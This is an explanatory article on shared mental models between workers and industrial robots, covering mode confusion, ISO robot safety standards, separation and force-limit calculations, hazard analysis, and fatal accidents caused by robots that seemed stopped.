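# Shared Mental Models Between People and Robots as a Safety Property

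## Mental models and shared mental models in work with robots

A mental model is what a person believes about how a system works and what it will do next. People use mental models to predict each other and machines whose inner workings they cannot see. Two parties have a shared mental model when their beliefs about the task, their roles and each other agree closely enough for each to predict the other's actions. Psychologists proposed the idea in the early 1990s, in research on team training. Robotics researchers later adopted it because people who work within reach of a moving arm constantly rely on guesses about where it will go. A wrong guess can get someone hurt even when every part of the installation works as designed.

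The 2025 ISO standard for industrial robots uses the term *collaborative application* for an installation where a person and a moving robot share a workspace for at least one task. The same robot arm may be harmless with a foam gripper and dangerous with a drill, but the older term, "collaborative robot", suggested that safety depended on the arm alone.

Suppose a worker assembles gearboxes at a bench with the help of a robot arm. The arm fetches parts from a tray, holds the gear housing while she fastens the bolts, and hands her tools. Her fingers are often a few centimetres from the gripper. She expects the arm to hold the housing until the last bolt is tight, and to stay away from the tray while she is reaching into it. The arm's controller also contains predictions, in stored data and calculations, about how long a bolt takes her, which tool comes next, and where her hands will be in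 half a second. A wrong prediction is often only a nuisance, as when a part arrives two seconds late. But if the arm swings to the tray while her hand is there, that is an *expectation mismatch*, a difference between what one party predicts and what the other does that changes what would be safe to do.

### Models of the task and of the teammate

*The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews, Lilly and colleagues, 2022), a review of the field, recounts that the psychologist Kenneth Craik wrote in 1943 that the mind works with "small-scale models" of reality. These models are crude, because people leave out most of the mechanism and keep whatever habits have worked. The review gives an example from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, of a user who clears a calculator many more times than necessary. Such a belief is a model, and more than a remembered fact, because a person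 can use it to predict what will happen. For example, a worker can predict the effect of pressing a foot pedal before she presses it.

Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993), in *Shared mental models in expert team decision making*, applied the idea of mental models to teams. They proposed that each member holds as many as four models. The task model covers what the team has to do and what can go wrong. At the bench, this includes the order of the bolts and how to fix a stripped thread. The equipment model covers how the technology works. The team model covers what the teammates are like, and the team interaction model covers who does what and how the members communicate. Later authors often combine the four into two, one of the task and one of the team.

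A robot is both equipment and a teammate, so these categories overlap. For example, a robot arm may move whenever a sensor detects a part in the tray. A worker who thinks of the arm as equipment may know this, but she may also think of it as a teammate and expect it to wait until she has finished, as a colleague would.

The hypothesis behind shared mental models is that people with similar models predict each other better and so coordinate better. There is decent evidence for this among humans. Lim and Klein (2006) studied 71 military combat teams and found that teams whose members had more similar models of their taskwork and teamwork tended to perform better. However, performing well is not the same as avoiding injury, and none of the teams included robots.

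More sharing does not always help. *Shared mental models and task decomposition*, a 2022 article on tasks that a team can split up, argues that members who work on separate parts do not all need similar models, and that needless overlap can overload them with information. In *Compositionality of Team Mental Models in Relation to Sharedness and Team Performance*, Jonker, van Riemsdijk and colleagues argue that some components of a team's model matter more than others, depending on circumstances. For example, a worker using a robot arm needs to know when it will let go but has no use for its joint angles.

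### What a robot can represent about a person

Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes (2020), in *A Survey of Mental Modeling Techniques in Human–Robot Teaming*, sort robots' models of people into first-order, second-order and shared ones. A first-order model represents what the person wants and believes, and therefore what she will probably do next. If the camera shows the worker turning toward the tool rack, the controller predicts that she will reach for the wrench. A second-order model represents the person's model of the robot. For example, the robot might estimate that she expects the arm to hold the housing for another ten seconds.

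The distinction between first-order and second-order models matters for safety. If the arm is about to let go early, a first-order model lets the controller predict where her hands will be at that moment, but the controller needs a second-order model to work out that she is not ready for the release and that the arm should wait or signal first.

The same division applies to the way a person models a robot, as You, Thomas and colleagues note in *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023). A worker who thinks "it hasn't noticed me" has a second-order model of the robot. They also explain why they chose a second-order model for their own robot. In their test task, a person and a robot must meet at a broken device and repair it at the same moment. A robot with a first-order model assumes the person acts without regard to it, so it cannot plan on her coming to meet it. A robot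 with a shared model, as they use the term, assumes that everyone on the team has the same expectations and reasons in the same way. In theory this gives optimal coordination, but they judge the assumption typically too strong when one of the team is human.

The word "shared" has two meanings in this literature. Team researchers use it to mean that two parties' models actually agree, which someone could in principle check. In robot planning, it can mean an assumption that a programmer writes into the robot. A robot arm whose planner assumes a shared model may stand opposite a worker who shares none of it, and the arm will then move as though she were certain to step back. Safety requires the team researchers' meaning, because the worker can predict the arm only if the two models actually agree.

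### Agreement is not accuracy

Situation awareness is one of several concepts closely related to shared mental models. As the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley developed the concept, it is a person's ability to perceive the relevant things around her, understand what they mean, and project what will happen next. Andrews and colleagues distinguish it from a mental model by how long it lasts. A mental model stays in long-term memory, and situation awareness arises when a person applies that model to the scene in front of her. For example, the worker's mental model includes the knowledge that the robot goes to the tray when its gripper is empty. Her situation awareness includes noticing that the gripper is empty now, which she can miss if she looks down at a bolt.

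Common ground, a term from the study of conversation, is what two parties have established between them and both take as settled, for instance that the next gearbox gets the long bolts. It can help to build a shared model, but agreeing on a single point does not let either party predict what the other will do an hour later. Trust is also distinct from a shared model, because it concerns how far a person is ready to rely on the robot arm. She may distrust the gripper because she understands it well, or rely on an arm she does not understand.

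Two parties can share a mental model that is wrong. Andrews and colleagues quote the psychologist Nancy Cooke on this point: "all team members could have similar knowledge and they could all be wrong." In the bench example, the gear housing has for years stood firmly by itself once four bolts were in, so the arm's program opens the gripper after the fourth bolt, and the worker expects it to. Then the supplier changes the casting, making one side heavier, and nobody updates the program or tells the worker. She tightens the fourth bolt and reaches past the housing for the next part. The gripper opens when she expects it to, and the housing tips onto her hand. The worker and the robot predicted each other's actions correctly, but both relied on the false belief that the housing would still stand by itself.

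Andrews and colleagues report that several authors omit accuracy from their definitions of a shared model. This does no harm when any choice works as long as everyone makes the same one, such as whether people in a corridor pass on the right or the left. The moment at which the gripper opens is partly a convention of this kind, since several timings might work if both parties knew which one applied. But the weight of the housing is a matter of fact, and agreeing on it protects nobody if the agreed figure is wrong.

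### When a worker's model is good enough

If a mental model must be accurate in some respects to be safe, it would help to know which ones. The worker cannot know everything about the arm, and she could not use a complete model at working speed. Aviation researchers met this problem earlier, because pilots know only part of what an autopilot does. In 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg and 87 people died. According to *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004), the pilots meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, about 1,000 feet a minute, but the autopilot was in a different mode, in which "3.3" on the display meant 3,300 feet a minute. Mode confusion is acting on the belief that a machine is in one operating state when it is in another.

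Degani and Heymann, who studied such failures in cockpits, formalized the problem. They drew the machine as a state diagram, with a circle for each condition it can be in and an arrow for each event that moves it from one to another. They drew the user's model as a second diagram, then combined the two so that each state in the combined diagram pairs the machine's actual state with the state the user thinks it is in. A search through these pairs shows whether the user can be wrong about the machine's state in a way that matters.

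For the bench robot, the method uses three states: Off, Running, and Waiting for a part. The robot goes from Off to Running when the worker presses start, from Running to Waiting when the tray is empty, and back to Running by itself when the sensor detects a new part. The stop button takes it to Off from any state. The worker's model has only Off and Running. She believes the robot is running if the arm is moving and off if the arm is still. Three robot states and two beliefs make six pairs, of which three can occur if the robot starts in Off and she notices at once whether the arm is moving.

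| Robot | Worker's belief | How the pair comes about | Safe to reach into the tray? | Does she think it safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Start of the shift | Yes | Yes |
| Running | Running | She presses start | No | No |
| Waiting | Off | The tray runs empty and the arm stops | No | Yes |

The last row is the dangerous one, and two events are enough to reach it. She sees a motionless arm and an empty tray, finds a part stuck in the feeder, and reaches in to free it. The part drops, the sensor detects it, and the arm moves to pick it up while her hand is still in the tray. She corrects her belief when she sees the arm move, but by then it is too late to help. This leaves aside whether a safety sensor or a force limit would protect her hand. Accidents with robots that only seemed to have stopped happen in much the same way.

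Not every mismatch between the worker's belief and the robot's state is dangerous. If she had believed the robot was Waiting when it was Off, she would have kept her hand out unnecessarily and lost a few seconds. Let *S*(*m*) be the set of actions that are safe when the robot is in state *m*, and let *b*(*u*) be the riskiest action she would take while holding belief *u*. Her model is adequate if *b*(*u*) belongs to *S*(*m*) for every pair (*m*, *u*) that can occur. At the bench, *S*(Off) contains both "reach in" and "keep clear", while *S*(Running) and *S*(Waiting) contain only "keep clear". The pair (Waiting, Off) fails because she would reach in while the robot was Waiting.

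One solution is to teach the user the third state. Another is to give her a different model with two states, Dead and Live, in which Live covers both Running and Waiting. This model is as incomplete as her old one and does not explain why the arm is still, but it passes the test because it separates the states that call for different behaviour. She also needs a way to observe which state the robot is in, and stillness is not enough, but a lamp that lights whenever the motors have power would work. A user's model can therefore leave out a great deal and still be safe, as long as it separates the states in which she has to behave differently and she can tell which one the robot is in.

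With three states, a person can do the search by hand. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, used a program that tries every possible sequence of events, and applied it to a case from a NASA simulator study of airline crews. A captain had set the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and level off. Near that height, the autopilot automatically switched to a mode that flies the levelling curve, which disarmed the setting that limits the climb. A tenth of a second later the captain adjusted the climb rate, which cancelled the levelling, and the aircraft climbed past 5,000 feet to about 5,500. Rushby described the autopilot with two variables and the pilot's belief with one, and required that the pilot believe the aircraft would level off if and only if it would. The program found the captain's sequence in 0.24 seconds. It also found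 a new divergence in a repair that two other researchers had worked out by hand. Correcting that divergence exposed another, and the next version passed.

Rushby then added a forgetful pilot, whose belief could flip at any moment, and a light that showed whether the climb limit was armed. If the pilot checked the light before every action, his belief matched the autopilot's state after every action, though not always in between. Rushby considered that enough because the surprises in his case followed from the pilot's actions. It would not be enough at the bench, where the arm can start by itself when the worker's hand is already in the tray. Her belief has to stay correct for as long as her hand is there.

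Bredereke and Lankenau applied the method to a real robot, an electric wheelchair that shares control with its driver and steers around obstacles. They counted only differences that matter for safety, and they dropped the requirement that the driver's mental model and the machine be equivalent. They argue that it is enough if the machine does everything the model requires and nothing it rules out. A driver who knows that either of two things could happen is surprised by neither. Their driver was Lankenau himself, who knew the chair well and had seen its source code. Even so, the program found two confusions that were new to them. In one, Lankenau's model had the wheels return to straight ahead whenever the chair stopped, but the joystick could turn them at a standstill, which in a tight spot can determine whether the chair clears an obstacle. They had already found a third confusion while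 writing the models down. The driver cannot see obstacles behind him, so the chair sometimes seems to him to brake for no reason.

After corrections, the program searched about 100,000 states and found no further confusion. That result holds only for one man's model, and only while he does not change it. The weak point of every such proof is the diagram of the user's mental model, which comes from interviews, training manuals or what an analyst finds plausible. In *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu describe the technique as proving that a suitably scaled model of a system has a property. Rushby adds that his method cannot detect problems that arise because an operator is overloaded or fails to recall the right model. It is much better at finding bad designs. In a remark that Bredereke and Lankenau quote, he attributes most of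 the reported surprises to automation so poorly designed that no plausible mental model could represent it accurately. In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) looked for ambiguities of that kind in the specification of a system for drivers and found 52 transitions that broke at least one of their rules on how the interface should show the driver the system's state.

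### Two senses of "safety property"

In formal methods, a safety property is a condition that no run of a system ever violates, such as "the arm never moves while the gate is open". A liveness property requires that something eventually happen, such as "the arm delivers the part". Rushby's checks all concern safety properties, and he relies on the fact that if a loose description allows everything the real machine can do and more, yet never breaks the condition, then the real machine never breaks it either. Engineers who deal with accidents use "safety property" in a weaker sense, for any feature that lowers the probability or severity of harm. A handrail is a safety property of a staircase in this sense, because it makes falls less likely without ruling them out.

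"The pair 'Waiting, believed Off' never occurs" is a safety property in the strict sense. An engineer can prove it about two diagrams but not about the worker, because people learn, forget and simplify. Bredereke and Lankenau call mental models unstable for this reason. A shared mental model between a person and a robot is therefore a safety property in the sense that a handrail is, because at best it makes a dangerous mismatch less likely. The strict sense is still useful in design for rejecting machines that would mislead even an attentive worker with a perfect memory.

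The claim that shared mental models make harm less likely requires measurement, and the research is weak on this point. Andrews and colleagues concluded in 2022 that inconsistent terms and a lack of effective ways to measure shared models between people and AI were hindering development of the concept. They list at least six kinds of metric in the literature on human teams, from plain similarity to how well each member knows the others' jobs. They also found that many experiments on shared mental models never measure one. One study assumed that a team had a shared model of the task because it had shared displays. The strength of the link between shared models and performance also varies with the type of measure, according to a 2010 meta-analysis cited in *Shared Mental Models*, UC San Diego's guide to the literature.

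Later work has made progress on the problem but has not solved it. A Georgia Tech dissertation, *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, develops metrics for partial and complete shared models and varies how correct the task model is and how complete the team model is. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) addresses a related quantity, common ground. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of empirical studies, calls the findings fragmented, and *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) notes that one study of team cognition was limited because its researchers had no way to evaluate the agents' mental models. The word "team" is also used loosely. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) describes two studies that both use the label "human-AI team" but have little in common besides the presence of an AI.

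A useful measure for the bench could be much narrower than any of these. It would record how often a worker is ready to do something that the robot's actual state makes dangerous, such as reach into the tray when the arm is still but the power is on. Andrews and colleagues mention two difficulties that would apply even here. Researchers can measure only what they think to ask about, so a team that had overlooked the Waiting state would not discover that the worker had overlooked it too. Asking questions can also change the worker's mental model. If she is asked whether a motionless arm can start by itself, she may begin to suspect that it can.

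## What physical safeguards guarantee and what they assume about people

A safeguard is a physical or control measure that limits harm whatever the person believes. If the worker at the bench reaches into the tray because she thinks the motionless arm is off, a safeguard may stop the arm before it reaches her hand, or keep the blow too weak to injure it. Both outcomes depend on facts such as how fast she moves and which part of her body is in the way, rather than on her mental model.

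### Fences, stops and reduced speed

The simplest safeguard is a fence with a gate. An interlock, which is a switch on the gate, stops the robot when the gate opens and keeps it stopped until someone closes the gate and presses a reset button outside. A light curtain replaces the gate with a row of beams and stops the robot when anything breaks one. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, notes that a robot cell does not need a fence, since scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can also protect people. She convened the ISO working group that revised ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots.

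Opening the gate triggers a protective stop, which ends all the hazardous motion the gate guards against. An emergency stop requires a person to notice the danger and press a button. The standard requires the protective stop to be more reliable. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the default is performance level d for a protective stop and level c for an emergency stop. Level d means less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, and level c means less than three. A safeguard therefore guarantees a low failure rate for its own hardware and software, provided people behave as its designer assumed.

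An arm can also be still without being in a protective stop. At the bench, the Waiting state is part of normal production. No safeguard has stopped the arm, so it can move without a reset when the next part arrives.

Some jobs put a person inside the fence while the motors have power, for example when a technician teaches the arm a new position. The standard limits the arm to 250 mm/s during this work. At that speed the arm takes 0.4 seconds to move 10 cm, which gives the technician some chance to see it coming and pull away. She also holds a three-position enabling switch. The arm can move only while she keeps the switch in the middle position, so it stops if she lets go or clenches her hand.

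### Speed and separation monitoring

Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot so that it is at rest before a person can reach it. Sensors measure the distance between them, and the controller stops the arm when that distance falls below a minimum, the protective separation distance. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, set out the formula from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification of 2016 for robots that work near people. With simpler letters than the original, it is:

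*S* = *H* + *R* + *B* + *C* + *U*₁ + *U*₂

The table gives a worked example for a robot that moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds, then brakes steadily to a stop in 0.3 seconds.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *H* | How far the person travels while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.3 s) | 0.64 m |
| *R* | How far the robot travels before it starts to brake | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
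| *B* | The robot's stopping distance | ½ × 1.0 m/s × 0.3 s | 0.15 m |
| *C* + *U*₁ + *U*₂ | How far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it, plus the uncertainty in the person's position and in the robot's | Allowance | 0.15 m |
| *S* | Protective separation distance | Sum | 1.04 m |

Engineers assume a walking speed of 1.6 m/s when the sensors do not measure how fast the person is moving. This assumed speed accounts for most of the required distance, so slowing the robot shortens it only up to a point. With the robot moving at 0.25 m/s and braking at the same rate, the distance is still about 0.46 m. Even for an arm that is barely moving, it is 0.31 m, because the person could cover 16 cm before the robot reacts, and the allowances add 15 cm.

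Under this safeguard, the arm could still hold the gear housing for the worker at the bench while a monitoring function checked that the arm did not move. However, the arm could not hand her a tool or fetch a part until she stepped back.

Faster equipment shortens the required separation distance. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 0.236 m for a modern arm moving at 5 m/s, before adding the intrusion allowance and the uncertainty in the person's position. That figure is optimistic because it assumes the arm stops from 5 m/s within 5 cm in a tenth of a second. An arm that brakes steadily over that time travels 25 cm, which raises the result to about 0.44 m.

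In most factories, an engineer calculates the protective separation distance once, for the worst case, and programs it into a laser scanner that sweeps the floor around the robot. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) examines the drawbacks of this approach in two working cells. In each, the robot stopped when someone entered an inner field and slowed when someone entered an outer one. The larger the inner field, the faster the robot can move, but the more often people who are only walking past enter it and cause a stop and a restart.

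The researchers used a camera to record people's movements over several shifts, then replayed those movements against different field sizes to find the size that caused the least lost time. In one cell the protective distance fell from 1.744 m to 1.435 m and still met the separation requirement, and productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. This is a useful gain from a small trial, but it does not help with close work, because the robot still stops for anyone within 1.4 m.

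### Power and force limiting

Power and force limiting permits contact but keeps force and pressure below the limits set for each part of the body. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the limits to a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. Those tests used slow, sustained pressure. For impacts shorter than half a second, ISO/TS 15066 sets limits at least twice as high, because tissue tolerates a brief load better.

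A controller cannot command a force in advance of a collision, so engineers convert the limit into a maximum speed. They treat the collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass, *m*ᵣ, is the part of the robot's inertia that takes part in the blow. The other, *m*ₕ, is the effective mass of the body part, and the spring is the tissue, with stiffness *k*. On contact the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, and at that moment the force is greatest. If the robot arrives at speed *v*, the energy in the spring is then ½*μv*², where *μ* = *m*ᵣ*m*ₕ / (*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ). A spring under force *F* stores *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two equal and solving for speed gives:

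*v* = *F* / √(*μk*)

Svarny and colleagues calculated the permitted speed for a blow to the chest from an arm with 23.9 kg of moving parts. The specification counts half of the moving mass plus any load, which gives 11.95 kg. With 40 kg for the chest, the reduced mass *μ* is about 9.2 kg. The pressure limit, applied over 1 cm², allows 240 newtons, and the chest's stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre, so the arm may move at up to 0.50 m/s. They ran it at 0.42 m/s and stopped it whenever the person's head came near, because the specification allows no impact to the head.

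The arm's speed limit depends on which body part it might hit and whether that part can move away. A free hand has an effective mass of about 0.6 kg and is easily pushed aside. A hand trapped against the bench cannot recoil, so Zanella and colleagues recommend treating its mass as infinite, which makes *μ* equal to the robot's whole effective mass. For the arm in this example, that cuts the permitted speed for a hand to less than a quarter, even if the force limit stays the same. Zanella and colleagues add that ISO/TS 15066 changes only the force limit for sustained contact and does not include the trapped case in the collision model. They also warn that counting half the moving mass is usually cautious but underestimates the danger in some positions of the arm.

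### What the 2025 revision changed

Until 2025, ISO 10218 covered industrial robots in general, and the detailed rules for sharing a workspace were in ISO/TS 15066, which was only a technical specification. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 incorporated most of these rules as requirements. Zanella and colleagues report that the methods for limiting contact carried over unchanged, so objections to the old limits apply equally to the new standard.

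The revision also states explicitly much that careful readers previously had to infer. The 2011 edition required only a few safety functions, according to Nelson Shea, and the new one requires more than 20. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the editions clause by clause in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. The additions they list include functions that limit the robot's stopping time and stopping distance. These matter for speed and separation monitoring because a protective distance is reliable only if the stopping figures used to calculate it are reliable.

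The new edition divides robots into two classes. Class I covers arms with a mass of at most 10 kg, a maximum force of 50 newtons and a speed of at most 250 mm/s. Their safety functions need only performance level b, which allows up to ten dangerous failures per million hours. Every other robot is in Class II and generally needs level d.

The change of name from "collaborative robot" to "collaborative application" means that the integrator, the company that assembles the installation, cannot rely on a robot's label and must also assess the tool, the workpiece and the program. The list of tasks to consider in that assessment grew from 10 to 22. Hartmann and colleagues also report a small change relevant to mode confusion: the annex on labels now has seven symbols instead of two, with signs for states such as "power off".

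### What the safeguards assume about people

| Safeguard | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Fence and interlock | Nobody is inside when the robot restarts, and nobody has disabled the switch. |
| Protective stop | The sensor detects the person while there is still time to stop. |
| Reduced speed | The person notices the arm and has room to move away. |
| Speed and separation monitoring | The sensors detect everyone, and nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s. |
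| Power and force limiting | The arm hits the expected body region with a blunt surface, and the person is not moving into it. |

The assumptions behind a fence can fail during maintenance. Suppose a technician goes through the gate to clear a jam and the gate swings shut behind her. A colleague who cannot see her presses the reset button. The interlock detects that the gate is closed but not whether the cell is empty, so the robot starts at full speed. A technician who needs to watch the robot run may also tape down the interlock switch so that she can work with the gate open. The interlock then protects no one, including the next person who walks in relying on it. The scope of the standard includes misuse only if the integrator could reasonably have foreseen it (ISO, 2025).

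Detection can fail even when no one makes a mistake. A scanner near the floor detects the worker's legs, but her outstretched arm may already be well inside the field, so the scanner needs a much larger intrusion allowance than the 0.15 m in the example. Cameras can follow her hands, but the robot's arm may block the view. Svarny and colleagues acknowledged that a hidden body part could make their system misjudge the distance, and that their camera had no safety rating.

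Sudden arm movements break the assumption about speed. A person can move a hand much faster than she walks, and the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, the standard that supplies the 1.6 m/s, uses 2.0 m/s for a hand reaching through a light curtain at close range. At that speed, a hand covers 0.80 m in the 0.4 seconds of the worked example, 16 cm more than the formula allows for. The extra 16 cm is more than the whole allowance for intrusion and uncertainty.

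Under power and force limiting, a collision does more harm when the person's hand is moving quickly toward the robot, because the collision formula uses the robot's speed relative to the body part. If the arm moves at 0.42 m/s and a startled worker jerks her hand toward it at 1.0 m/s, they meet at 1.42 m/s, and the impact energy is more than eleven times what the robot's speed alone would produce. A controller that limits only the arm's speed cannot prevent this.

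The force limits are based on tests with blunt surfaces of at least 1 cm², so they are unreliable for sharp tools. The permitted speed is proportional to the contact area, so if the tool in the chest example touched only 0.1 cm², the limit would drop from 0.50 m/s to 0.05 m/s. Even that calculation assumes that tissue fails in the same way under a point as under a pad.

Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, dropped weights with wedge-shaped, pointed and thin-edged tips on pig claws (351 impacts) and chicken drumsticks (117 impacts) as stand-ins for human hands. They used the results to choose a speed of 100 mm/s for a robot holding a Phillips screwdriver, less than half of the 250 mm/s that counts as reduced speed. At 100 mm/s, the screwdriver pinned a pig claw against a wall 16 times and left an imprint in 8 cases, but never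 broke the skin. The result is encouraging, but heat treatment at slaughter toughens pig skin, and three repetitions per setting were too few for statistics.

The contact energy a robot is allowed depends heavily on the shape of the part that touches the person. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) allows 0.49 joules for a blunt contact with the hand, but only 0.02 joules if a sharp corner traps the hand against something. The paper's robot, with an effective mass of about 4.3 kg at the point of contact, would reach the blunt limit at 0.48 m/s and the sharp one at just under 0.1 m/s. At 250 mm/s it would carry more than six times the energy allowed for the trapped hand.

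### The cost of the worst case, and how to reduce it

Worst-case assumptions protect people well because they cover almost everything a person might do, for whatever reason. If the arm can always stop before the worker walks into it at 1.6 m/s, it makes no difference whether she misread its state, forgot about it or tripped, so the designer does not have to predict her behavior. The drawback is that the robot must treat her as if she were about to walk into it, even when she is standing still and tightening a bolt.

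Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey of German system integrators in which 75% said that safety standards limit the performance of collaborative robots. Yet companies were also reluctant to change a safety design that had passed its acceptance test, since any change requires a new risk assessment. A safeguard that constantly interrupts work also gives people a reason to switch it off, and it then no longer protects anyone, however careful its assumptions.

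Reachability analysis restricts the robot less because it calculates a new worst case at every moment instead of assuming one for the whole shift. SARA shield, a system built by Thumm and colleagues, does this in every control cycle, about 167 times a second on their robot. It uses the person's measured position to calculate everywhere each part of their body could reach in the time the robot would need to make its next small movement and then slow to a safe state. It does the same for each part of the robot. If the two regions do not overlap, the robot may make the movement.

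If they overlap, contact is possible, and the program checks whether the robot could trap her against the table or between two parts of the arm. It can rule this out when the gap is wider than the body part or when the arm is moving away from the surface. It then compares the robot's energy with the limit for a trapped or a free body part. If the movement fails the test, the robot carries out the last braking plan that passed. Because the robot starts at rest and always has a checked braking plan, it can always stop safely as long as the assumptions hold.

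To compare methods, the researchers recorded six people doing five close-proximity tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and simulated how much of its planned movement a robot would complete beside them. With a fixed rule that stopped the robot whenever anyone came within 1.17 m of its base, it completed 6.8% of what it would have done with no safeguard. A constant speed limit of 250 mm/s raised this to 38.5%. Stopping at the last possible moment, based on reachable regions and with no contact allowed, gave 59.2%, and SARA shield gave 92.6%. The comparison may flatter the fixed rule, because Svarny and colleagues, who derived the 1.17 m, added the length of the arm to it when they measured from the base.

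The robot stood still while the researchers recorded the six people, so nobody had to react to its movements. A trial with a moving robot gave similar figures, 93.7% for SARA shield and 55.9% for the version without contact. Separate tests with force sensors and a pendulum confirmed that the robot's impacts stayed within the chosen limits.

The method still needs a measurement of the person's position with a known maximum error, which the researchers obtained from a laboratory motion-tracking system. It also assumes that no part of the person's body approaches the robot faster than 1.6 m/s and that they do not actively move into a harmful contact. A worker who expects the arm to stay where it is and reaches quickly across its path can violate both assumptions.

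## How a mistaken expectation leads to an injury

A false belief about a robot does no harm until someone acts on it. The worker at the bench may think all morning that the motionless arm is off and not get hurt. But when she reaches into the tray because she believes this, she puts her hand where the arm can hit it, and she can be injured without anyone making another mistake.

Once the arm moves, she has little time to correct herself. People take roughly a quarter of a second to start responding to something they see, and in that time an arm moving at 1 m/s covers 25 cm.

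An unexpected movement can also injure someone who was in a safe place. If the arm swings past closer than she expected, she may flinch, and her hand or head may jerk into its path. A rapid, uncontrolled movement caused by startle or surprise is called an involuntary motion. Researchers can provoke one safely in a laboratory, but most of the evidence on injuries that begin with a decision to reach into a machine comes from accident reports.

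### Automation surprises and process models

In the 1990s, the human-factors researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how airline pilots lose track of what their autopilots are doing. They used the term *automation surprise* for when a crew finds the automation doing something they did not expect. Pilots often noticed the problem from the aircraft's behavior rather than from the displays. Mode confusion was a frequent cause. Sarter and Woods traced much of it to systems that change mode by themselves, for example on reaching a set altitude, and indicate this with only a small change on a display. Pilots who have given no command have little reason to look for that change.

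The robot arm at the bench also changes state without a command, and the worker has much less time to recover than a flight crew whose aircraft has climbed past its assigned altitude.

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such problems in a design before anyone gets hurt. Older methods of hazard analysis focus mostly on parts that might break. STPA also covers accidents in which every part works but a controller gives the wrong command for the situation. A controller, which can be a person or a computer, chooses commands using a *process model*, a representation of the current state of whatever it controls. A person's process model is a mental model. Feedback keeps the process model up to date, and if the feedback is missing, late or ambiguous, the model becomes wrong.

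The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of the controllers with the commands and feedback that pass between them. The next step is to ask how each command could be unsafe. Leveson distinguishes four ways:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example at the bench |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives a command that the situation requires | The worker does not press stop before she reaches into the tray. |
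| Someone gives a command that the situation makes dangerous | A colleague presses start while her hand is in the tray. |
| The command comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | She frees the jammed part first and presses stop afterwards. |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The gripper stops holding the housing before the last bolt is tight. |

The analyst then looks for reasons a controller would do each of these things. The worker might not press stop because her only feedback is a motionless arm, which looks the same in Off and in Waiting. One resulting design requirement could be that the arm must stay in Waiting until someone presses start.

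The analyst examines the arm's computer in the same way. The computer sends the arm to the tray because its process model includes the new part but not the worker's hand, which no sensor reports. STPA suits collaborative applications because the person and the robot act on the same objects and either can have the wrong model. It produces a list of scenarios without probabilities, and it can miss a scenario that no analyst thought of.

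### A stopped robot that was still live

In December 2015, a driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water-bottling plant in Washington State. The Washington State FACE Program's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) describes the death. When the forklift's sensors detected an obstacle, it stopped and sounded an alarm until someone removed the obstacle. It then resumed work immediately, unless a worker had first pressed the emergency stop. Strips of plastic wrap torn off the pallets often triggered the alarm. State investigators believe the man bent or knelt under the raised forks, outside the area the sensors covered, and pulled out a strip of plastic. The forks came down and crushed him against the vehicle.

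In STPA's terms, he did not give a command that the situation required, the emergency stop. He apparently expected the stopped vehicle to stay stopped. The vehicle's controller also had a faulty process model. It treated an empty sensor field as a clear path, so removing the plastic restarted the vehicle. The manufacturer's manual required the emergency stop, and signs on the vehicle warned people not to stand under the forks. He may never have learned the emergency stop rule, or he may have known it and skipped the stop for a job that took a few seconds.

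Several other deaths follow a similar pattern. *Temp worker crushed to death by robot*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, describes the death of a 20-year-old temporary worker at a car-parts factory in June 2016. The assembly line had stopped, and she and three colleagues entered a robotic station to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted abruptly and crushed her. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued citations for 23 violations.

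A case summary from Michigan State University is even closer to the bench example. A man was kneeling in front of a parts rack when the robot that served it started to move. His colleagues said the robot had problems whenever its sensors did not detect a part on the rack. He seems to have entered through a gate that should have shut the cell down, but colleagues found the gate closed, with the key in the interlock and the robot in automatic mode. He had not put his own padlock on the key, a precaution that stops others from restarting a machine while someone is inside.

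Sometimes the person who is mistaken is not the one who gets hurt. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*, an account on a safety website, describes an 18-year-old who was cleaning a sensor inside a robot enclosure in December 2024. He was right that the robot was stopped, since the entrance sensors had stopped it when he went in. A colleague who did not know he was still inside then reset the robot from the control panel, and it killed him.

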